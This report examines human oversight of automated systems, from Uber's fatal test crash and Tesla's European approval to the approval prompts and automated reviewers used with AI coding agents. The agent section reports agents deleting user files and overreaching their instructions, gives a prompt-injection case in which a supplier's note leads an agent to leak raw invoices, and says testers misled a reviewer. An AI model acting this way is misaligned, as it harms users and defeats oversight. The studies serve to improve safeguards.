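Arizona had no process for approving such tests. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management and the state's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and that the state have experts review the plan before granting a permit. A reviewer could have learned about the one-second delay, the disabled Volvo brakes and the single operator from Uber's documents, without testing the car.

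When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in the car. A new camera alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. The revised software also stored an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

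### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Tesla's system offers partial automation. It steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the conditions for type approval of such systems, in which an authority approves a design before anyone may sell it.

Several of its rules address faults like those in Tempe. The car must have emergency braking, and the assistance system may not switch it off. Drivers must be able to override the system at any time. The maker must describe the conditions the system cannot handle, and the system must warn the driver when it detects one.

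The regulation treats drivers' overreliance on the system as a predictable danger. It therefore requires the car to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver ignores a series of warnings, the car must come to a safe stop. UNECE acknowledges that this monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but not whether the driver is thinking about the road.

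According to ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership, the original rules required hands on the wheel and an alarm after the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds. In Tempe, such an alarm would have sounded about one second before the impact, just as the operator looked up. But it would also have sounded during her longer glances down earlier in the trip, which might have persuaded her to put the phone away.

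The regulation also requires makers to provide educational material for drivers, though UNECE concedes that no rule can guarantee that drivers read or understand it. Makers should also avoid marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading.

A UN working party has since adopted draft amendments to the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but had reservations about extending hands-off driving and letting the system start manoeuvres. Norway was concerned that driver assistance would come too close to automated driving while the driver remained responsible for everything the car did.

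### How the Dutch authority tested Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system that Tesla then called Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to grip it immediately. Sensors check whether their eyes are on the road and their hands are free. According to RDW, the system gives a series of signals to a driver who seems inattentive and temporarily locks out one who persistently ignores the road. Drivers must also complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they first switch the system on.

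Some of the system's features did not comply with existing rules. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) explains that the approval includes exemptions, under a procedure for new technology that requires the maker to show at least an equivalent level of safety. The departures from the rules included continuous hands-off driving outside motorways and a speed control that could follow other traffic when the system could not determine the speed limit with confidence.

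RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. The assessment also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. RDW checked how Tesla collected its data and had its own experts review Tesla's statistical analysis.

This was a much more demanding assessment than most AI systems receive. Electrek (2026) reported that the rules also required Tesla, after approval, to notify RDW of safety-critical incidents and submit performance reports at least once a year. RDW later made the reports monthly, which gives it a better chance of noticing if drivers become careless or an update causes problems.

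Certifying a supervised system partly means predicting how its supervisors will behave. Traficom describes the driver's monitoring and intervention as the system's main means of managing risk. RDW could test whether the car detects a driver who looks away, but not how thousands of customers would behave after a year of uneventful commuting.

RDW has also softened its conclusion. In April it said strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other driver-assistance systems. In June it gave the same reason for saying the system was "at least as safe".

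### What 24 million kilometres can show

According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system drove about 24 million kilometres between its approval and mid-June 2026 "without any relevant incidents". By the rule of three, the true rate is below about one relevant incident per 8 million kilometres, with 95% confidence.

RDW does not define which incidents count as relevant, and how reassuring the record is about safety depends on that definition. Regulation 171 defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision, with the system switched on, in which someone needs medical attention or an airbag or similar device goes off. If RDW meant this, the record is moderately reassuring about serious crashes.

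Covering 24 million kilometres without a death provides very little evidence about a fleet's death rate. The Netherlands has roughly one road death for every 200 million kilometres motor vehicles travel, so the upper bound of one per 8 million is 25 times the ordinary rate. A fleet with the ordinary death rate would have an 89% chance of covering 24 million kilometres without a death, and a fleet five times as deadly would still have a 55% chance.

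To be 95% confident that the system was no deadlier than ordinary traffic, RDW would need about 600 million kilometres without a death. At the pace of those first two months, that would take about four and a half years, and Tesla would update the software many times in that period.

The 24 million kilometres also average only about 600 per car, which many owners drive in a few weeks, hardly enough time for complacency to develop. The figure is for cars equipped with the system, and they may have driven some of that distance with it switched off.

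### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

Tesla opened the approval process in November 2024 with a letter to RDW that linked to its own safety report. The company has claimed that the system is up to ten times safer than human drivers. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (June 2026) reported on a Reuters investigation in which independent researchers called the figures misleading.

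One objection was that Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag went off, but compared them with national statistics that included milder crashes. If one crash in five set off an airbag, a system exactly as safe as the average driver would appear five times safer. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks newer safety equipment. The researchers also criticised Tesla's estimate of the benefits of wider use, which assumed that Teslas would replace every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles.

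RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). RDW said its assessment compared test cars using the system in Europe with recent Teslas without it, and that it had also gathered its own data.

Both groups in that comparison were new Teslas, so the objection about old cars doesn't apply. But it is still unclear who was driving. In Finland, Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials. If trained employees also drove the test cars in RDW's comparison, they may have caught more of the system's errors than ordinary customers will.

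Outsiders can't settle the matter because the file is confidential. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Tesla asked for confidentiality in 2024. RDW says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information and that it is as open as the law allows. Tesla did, however, repeatedly announce a date on which it expected approval, and RDW once had to respond publicly.

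If RDW published the crash counts, distances and rules for comparing them, independent researchers could repeat the analysis without seeing Tesla's code. Secrecy about software designs is understandable, but this information reveals little about how a product works.

### One certificate, many countries

An EU state may recognise another state's provisional approval before the EU as a whole decides. By September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had done so without running their own tests, according to Popa. By early December, nearly a dozen countries had joined the Netherlands.

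Recognition saves a great deal of duplicated work, but it also means that a dozen approvals may contain no more evidence than one. If RDW overlooked a fault, every country that relied on its certificate has overlooked it too. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected that a committee that meets behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in European cities and on rural roads based on a single national approval.

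Finland's agency, Traficom, examined the approval more closely before deciding. It thought well of the system overall and said the system often made safer decisions than a human driver. But it worried about the moment when the driver has to take over. A driver whose hands are in their lap must first grip a wheel that may already be turning. If that takes half a second at 80 km/h, the car travels another 11 metres.

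Traficom also looked at overtaking on Finland's winding two-way roads, where hills and bends block the view, and at sudden mistakes on ice. Dutch test drivers would rarely meet these conditions at home. The driver may have to recognise a mistake before the system asks for help, and the system can react faster than a person.

### Sleeping drivers and a disputed prompt

American drivers have used a version of the system for longer. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are on the road. An NBC News investigation, which Popa describes, found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted while driving, and 13 California police citations to drivers. Some owners get around the cabin camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads or photographs of themselves.

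The videos show that people can evade the monitoring, but not how many do. RDW warns that the American and European software versions are not comparable. Still, one owner who sleeps at the wheel said, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away," and that reason would apply anywhere.

An improvement in the software can therefore increase the number of accidents. For example, if a system makes 1,000 dangerous errors a year and drivers catch 90% of them, 100 go uncaught. If an update then halves the errors to 500, but drivers relax and catch only 70%, 150 go uncaught.

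Raja Krishnamoorthi, a US congressman, asked federal regulators in September whether the camera works when drivers cover it or wear sunglasses. He also questioned a prompt that encourages a driver who seems drowsy to "stay focused with FSD". The system needs an alert supervisor, and the prompt appears when the car has detected that the driver may not be alert. Even if a tired driver is safer with the system on than without it, a prompt to pull over and rest would not rely on the driver staying alert.

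### The November changes and the December vote

Tesla's European system originally let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the detected limit. Tesla argued that the system sometimes misread limits, and that a car keeping strictly to them could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom pointed out that the setting also let drivers speed deliberately. The 2024 text of Regulation 171 forbids a default margin above the detected limit.

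In early November, RDW approved cutting the margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a road with a limit of 80 km/h, the highest setting fell from 120 km/h to 88 km/h. A car has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy at 120 km/h as at 80 km/h, and 1.21 times as much at 88 km/h. RDW also said the system's new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, would appear on the car's display and in the manual.

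Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that Tesla also tightened its driver monitoring, and that the changes followed pressure from France, Germany and other countries. Outside scrutiny therefore changed the interface and also decided whether Tesla could sell the product. The speed cap is the easiest change to verify, because an inspector can try to set a higher speed. Establishing whether the new name makes drivers more careful is much harder.

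The EU had not voted as of 5 December 2026, although Traficom had expected a decision in October. In late November, The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the meeting had moved to 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The six countries that allowed the system in September together had about 42 million people, or 9% of that population, so the larger states will decide the outcome.

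France, which had been one of the main critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. It also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. The European Commission was still calling for safety changes, according to Matta in *Tesla FSD*. Claims Journal reports that the national approvals will also lapse if the vote fails. Tesla would then lose permission in countries where customers already use the system.

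### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

Insurers are well placed to judge driver assistance because they see claims from cars with and without each feature. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reported little evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented more crashes than emergency braking and similar equipment already did. It described partial automation as a convenience rather than a safety technology.

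Emergency braking monitors the driver, much as a bar-code check on a hospital ward monitors the staff, whereas partial automation leaves the driver to monitor the system.

In March 2024, the same institute rated the safeguards in 14 partial-automation systems on how well they monitored drivers and responded to inattention. It rated 11 poor and only one acceptable, and none earned the top rating. Those ratings predate the current European rules and Tesla's latest changes, but they show how little driver monitoring some carmakers provided when nobody required more.

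Reminders do change how drivers behave. In another IIHS study from 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot, an earlier assistance system, for a month and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the wheel, and after the first week they let far fewer warnings escalate. They may have become more attentive or learned how much movement would stop the warnings. The institute concluded that better safeguards were needed to turn this change in behaviour into real attention.

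The NTSB investigated fatal and non-fatal crashes of partially automated cars in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, and found that drivers had been inattentive and had relied too much on the system. After the Florida crash, it asked six carmakers to develop better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged.

None of this shows that Tesla's current system is unsafe. It is more capable than the systems in the insurers' studies, and cameras can detect when a driver looks away, which a steering-wheel sensor would miss. But a carmaker that claims a large safety benefit is claiming something that earlier partial automation did not clearly provide.

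### Cars without a driver

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, removed the driver instead. Its cars carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, so they cannot rely on a bored person to correct their mistakes.

| | Uber's test car, 2018 | Tesla in the Netherlands, 2026 | Waymo in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | None | Type approval after 18 months of tests | State permits for driverless operation and for carrying passengers |
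| Supervisor | One employee in the car | The customer | Remote staff, when the car asks |
| Help for the supervisor | An alert 0.2 seconds before impact | Attention monitoring, warnings and lockout | Questions from the car, with views from its cameras |

Waymo calculated that over 127 million driverless miles through September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, but US rules require the company to report crashes, so outsiders can check much of the underlying data.

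The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined liability claims from an earlier 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The difference remained large when Swiss Re compared Waymo only with people driving the newest cars, which answers the objection researchers raised about Tesla's statistics.

Critics, including Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has made this argument for years, accept that Waymo's fleet has a good record on common crashes but doubt that it has driven far enough to show whether it reduces deaths. About 1.25 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so ordinary traffic would have produced only one or two deaths over the fleet's 127 million miles. A difference of one death either way could easily be chance.

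Average crash rates can also hide unusual faults. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times. Waymo recalled its software that December. A software fault can repeat the same mistake across the whole fleet, so it can endanger more children than one human driver's mistake at a single stop. But Waymo can also correct every car with one update, much faster than all human drivers could be retrained.

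Permits give regulators a way to act when something goes wrong. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, a rival service, struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

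People still help Waymo's cars, but they answer questions instead of watching the road. If a car can't determine whether a lane is closed, it can send a question to a remote worker and wait for the answer. This doesn't help with mistakes the car doesn't detect, a limitation shared by the hospital's system, which refers only doubtful letters to a nurse. Requests can also pile up when many cars need help at once. This happened in December 2025, when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights and some Waymo cars blocked junctions while they waited for confirmation.

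## Does asking a person to approve each action make AI agents safer?

Asking a person to approve each action stops some of an AI agent's mistakes, but people still approve most dangerous actions. In one test, 1,053 participants caught about one in seven of them. Prompts that show an action's consequences work better, although they take longer to read and people refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic has now made automated review the default in its coding agent, and OpenAI offers it in its own.

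### Where a prompt interrupts an agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as programs that read files, send email or run commands. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a structured request called a tool call. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then writes its next call. One session can include hundreds of these cycles, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). An approval prompt shows a person the proposed action, and the harness waits for an answer before carrying it out.

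Suppose the hospital replaces its referral system with an agent that also books appointments and writes to patients. For each referral letter, it might search the clinic's calendar, reserve a slot and message the patient. If a nurse has to approve each step, she can stop a wrong booking before the patient hears about it. But if the prompt is only "reserve 14 March for patient 20817", she has no reason to object unless she also knows what the letter said.

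*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. A single programming task, such as reorganising the code that logs users in, can trigger dozens of prompts. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which usually run on a programmer's own computer and can change or delete anything the programmer can.

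### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits before it starts work, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

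Most actions are harmless, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence that human reviewers are tired. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves 99% of the requests it receives.

Anthropic got a better measure from 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Once in each session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

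| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated reviewer caught 89%. Using both would have caught only six more commands than the reviewer alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

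Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline is often called approval fatigue. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Programmers protecting their own work might also read more carefully than the testers, who had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its automated reviewer is better than people at this task.

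Many users avoid the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had told the company's coding agent, Codex, to run any command beginning with "python" without asking. Python is a general programming language, so that rule permits almost anything, including deleting files.

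### Reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of them, the agent was confirmed to have caused harm. The others were demonstrations of how an attacker could cause harm, or flaws that nobody had yet shown to be harmful.

Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Six reports involved both problems. The two problems are connected, because people who face hundreds of uninformative prompts have good reason to switch them off.

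Commands can be hard to judge even for someone who reads them. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's whole home directory, because "~" also stands for that directory. A user who wanted the file gone could easily have approved the command.

The reports can't show how often approval prompts succeed, because hardly anyone posts online about a deletion they refused. Among the reported failures with a known outcome, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

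### Letting users write the rules

Letting people decide in advance what an agent may do is one way to reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for its tasks. The other seven were overreach: actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

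One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
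|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking a person to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 percentage points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Necessary actions mostly went ahead in all three groups.

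Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 when the prompt appeared.

But people who chose "ask" were only going back to approving actions one at a time, so they should have been about as safe as the first group. If they had approved overreach at the first group's rate of 40%, they would have blocked about 61% of it, slightly more than that group did. The whole gap comes from their approving overreach more often, and the experiment can't show why they did. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already been careful. They did not feel less in control than the other groups, even though they blocked less.

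Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped all of these attempts without blocking any necessary action. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose one. However, they didn't know what would come up that day, and "never" is a strong commitment when a future task might require the information.

The automated reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. If it had instead blocked every uncertain case, it would have stopped all seven, along with three necessary actions.

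Overreach isn't always harmful, though. Most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many travellers would welcome one. No real money or data was at stake. Yan also added 19 people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals. If someone always allows messages to one colleague, it could propose a rule for that colleague and keep asking about new recipients. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. If a nurse has clicked "yes" 40 times without reading, a rule based on those clicks would keep approving the kinds of requests she never reviewed.

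### Showing the consequence instead of the step

An action can look harmless by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks suspicious. The experiment used attacks of this kind, but an agent that copied the wrong rows by mistake would make the same request.

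Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four prompt designs, 20 to each. Each volunteer judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
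| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last design quoted the user's instruction at the top and described the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending action. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether this broke the instruction. Each statement was linked to the logged events behind it.

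Most of the improvement came from giving people extra information, which cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. Arranging the facts better appeared to cut them further, to 24.2%. The adjusted reduction from rearranging was 7.9 points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so it may have made no difference. People decided about five seconds faster with the arranged version. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

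Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which is far more than a real user would meet. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, replacing the shortest prompt with the best one would stop one more unsafe action in about every 3,200 requests. Over those requests, people would refuse about 190 more legitimate actions and spend an extra 15 hours reading. That would be worthwhile for transferring money or deleting patient records, but hardly for editing a draft. The real figures would probably be worse, because people miss more errors when errors are rare.

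Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that supplies the facts shown in the approval prompt. It records which files the agent has read, copied and shared, and can block an action without asking anyone. In 120 runs with hidden malicious instructions, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 43.3% of runs when all its requests were approved, and in 5.0% when the software blocked actions automatically. For a second agent, the rate fell from 48.3% to 5.8%. With blocking, each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

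These percentages are of all runs, including those in which the agent never attempted anything unsafe, so they aren't directly comparable with the volunteers' results. The first agent proposed an unsafe action in 58 runs and carried one out in 6 when the blocking was on, or about one in ten. People using the best prompt approved about one in four unsafe actions. The comparison is still rough because the scenarios differed, and both agents ran on small models.

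The automatic gate also needs a complete record of what the agent has done. When the researchers removed part of the record, the gate detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%, and the agent finished only 77% of its legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software block clear violations and asking a person only when evidence is missing, with a prompt that lists what is missing.

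### When more prompts catch fewer errors

Like hospital alarms, approval prompts can lower safety if there are so many that they tire the person answering them. In an invented example, the hospital's agent takes 1,000 actions a day. Of these, 200 change or cancel appointments, and 10 of the 200 are wrong. The other 800 are routine reminders, of which 2 are wrong.

| What the nurse reviews | Her catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
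|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 changes and cancellations | 60% | 6 | 6 |
| All 1,000 actions | 30% | 3.6 | 8.4 |

The extra 800 prompts contain two errors, but they leave the nurse less attention for the ten errors that matter more. Reviewing everything would be better only if her catch rate stayed above 50%.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds this idea into a computer model. A program gives each of 125 actions a risk score, and those above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, C. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. After ℓ reviews it is

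r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, she reaches the minimum by the 65th review. Turan then varied the threshold to find the safest share of actions to send her.

| Capacity (reviews before tiring) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
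| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewer took part, and Turan says that the result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue. Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous, and deliberately chose many hard cases. The model is useful for showing that reviewing every action can be the wrong policy, but not for setting the number of prompts. Anthropic's testers also did worse after many prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. But they caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so the model's fresh reviewer is far too accurate.

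### What vendors do now

A July 2026 report on managing the risks of AI agents, part of the Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), concluded that approving each action becomes impossible for people as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. It recommended asking for human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is. People could then give more freedom to agents that prove reliable.

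A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts by limiting which files and networks an agent can reach. The agent works freely inside it and needs permission only to do something outside. OpenAI's Codex uses this approach, and in a sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would have required a person's approval, but a separate AI agent reviewed them instead and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three.

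A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. An agent needs access to a project's files to work on them, so it can also ruin them. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents doing this, and of sandboxes that blocked legitimate work so often that users turned them off.

Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer, auto mode, in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*) and made it the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August. Reading files and editing those in the current project need no review. For anything riskier, a fast first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The user has to step in after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

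In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

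OpenAI's reviewer caught 90% of artificial examples of the same problem. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer guarantees nothing, because testers found ways to mislead it and it never checks what happens inside the sandbox.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and Anthropic used a model to judge the harm. The comparison using planted commands is stronger evidence that automated review works better than an ordinary user clicking through prompts. Neither comparison shows that automated review works better than a careful expert, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

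If an action can be undone, nobody has to approve it beforehand. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also records the state of the files after each command, so the agent can see what it changed and undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, YoloFS was still holding the changes, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and needed fewer answers from the user.

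This replaces many small decisions with one large one at the end, which people may take more seriously, as they do when they reject Claude Code's plans. But some effects, such as leaking a password, can't be undone, so YoloFS still asks for approval before an agent reads a sensitive file. The hospital could let its agent draft a day's bookings for a nurse to check in the evening, but it would need a separate check before the agent told a patient that an appointment was cancelled.

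### Whether anyone certifies these designs

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents. It combines adversarial testing with an audit of the organisation's controls, according to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* by BSI, the British standards organisation that audits the operational controls. The audit firm Schellman says the scheme includes human review of flagged outputs, formal approval processes and tests for unauthorised tool calls. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* reports that certification usually takes four to eight weeks and that the coding agent Cursor has been through it.

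As with other kinds of human supervision, an auditor can easily confirm that an approval process exists, but has to plant errors, such as the dangerous commands Anthropic used, to find out whether it works. The result also depends on settings that customers can change. If an agent was certified while it asked before deleting files, the certificate is little evidence that the agent is safe for a customer who has turned those prompts off.

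Public standards are at an earlier stage. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme on agents in February 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity.

Automated reviewers are easier to test than people because a laboratory can run them on thousands of cases without fatigue affecting the results. Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking Anthropic's reviewer with simulated harmful actions. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses this exposed, and the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

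## How should effort and legal responsibility be divided among the three?

An organisation should spend its next dollar on whichever precaution prevents the most harm given those it already has. The law should generally hold liable whoever could have prevented an accident most cheaply. For most AI systems, that makes the maker responsible for the error rate and the interface, and the organisation using the system responsible for staffing and for choosing which decisions to hand over to it. Both rules are hard to apply because the value of each precaution depends on the others.

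### How the precautions affect one another

The hospital's referral system makes 1,000 errors a year, and the nurses catch 60% of them, leaving 400. If testing leads to repairs that halve the error rate, the number the nurses miss will depend on whether they still catch 60%.

| Nurses' catch rate after the repairs | Errors reaching the nurses | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 60% | 500 | 200 |
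| Falls to 50% because they relax | 500 | 250 |
| Falls to 20% | 500 | 400 |

Halving an AI system's errors does not reduce the number that get past nurses if the share they miss doubles. Good supervision is easier to spoil in this way, because nurses who catch 90% of errors would only have to slip to 80%, while nurses who catch 60% would have to fall to 20%.

Testing and supervision can partly substitute for each other. If testing halves the error rate, it prevents 500 uncaught errors a year when nobody checks the system, 200 when nurses catch 60% of errors, and 100 when they catch 80%.

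Interface design depends on supervision, since a better screen prevents no errors if no nurse looks at it. The exception is an interface used by someone other than the supervisor. For example, a referral form with a question about weight loss for the family doctor can prevent errors before the AI system processes the letter.

### When layers fail for the same reason

In 300 of the 1,000 misfiled referrals, the family doctor left out the decisive symptom. The nurses can't catch these errors, so the 600 they do catch all come from the other 700. If a laboratory tests the system only on complete letters, and the maker's repairs remove 500 of those 700 errors, 200 remain. Nurses who are as alert as before would catch about 171 of them and miss about 29. With the 300 they can't catch, about 329 errors would get through, instead of the 200 that the simple formula predicts.

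The nurses' overall catch rate has fallen from 60% to 34%, although they work as they did before. A manager who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that they had stopped paying attention. The hospital would do better to change the referral form. If the form captured the missing symptom in 200 of the 300 cases, and the system then classified those letters correctly, uncaught errors would fall from 400 to 200 without new tests or extra nurses.

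Using a second AI system as the checker can create the same problem. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an evaluation by Elliot Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A checker that uses different information, such as the patient's blood tests, is less likely to repeat the first system's mistake.

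### What each dollar buys

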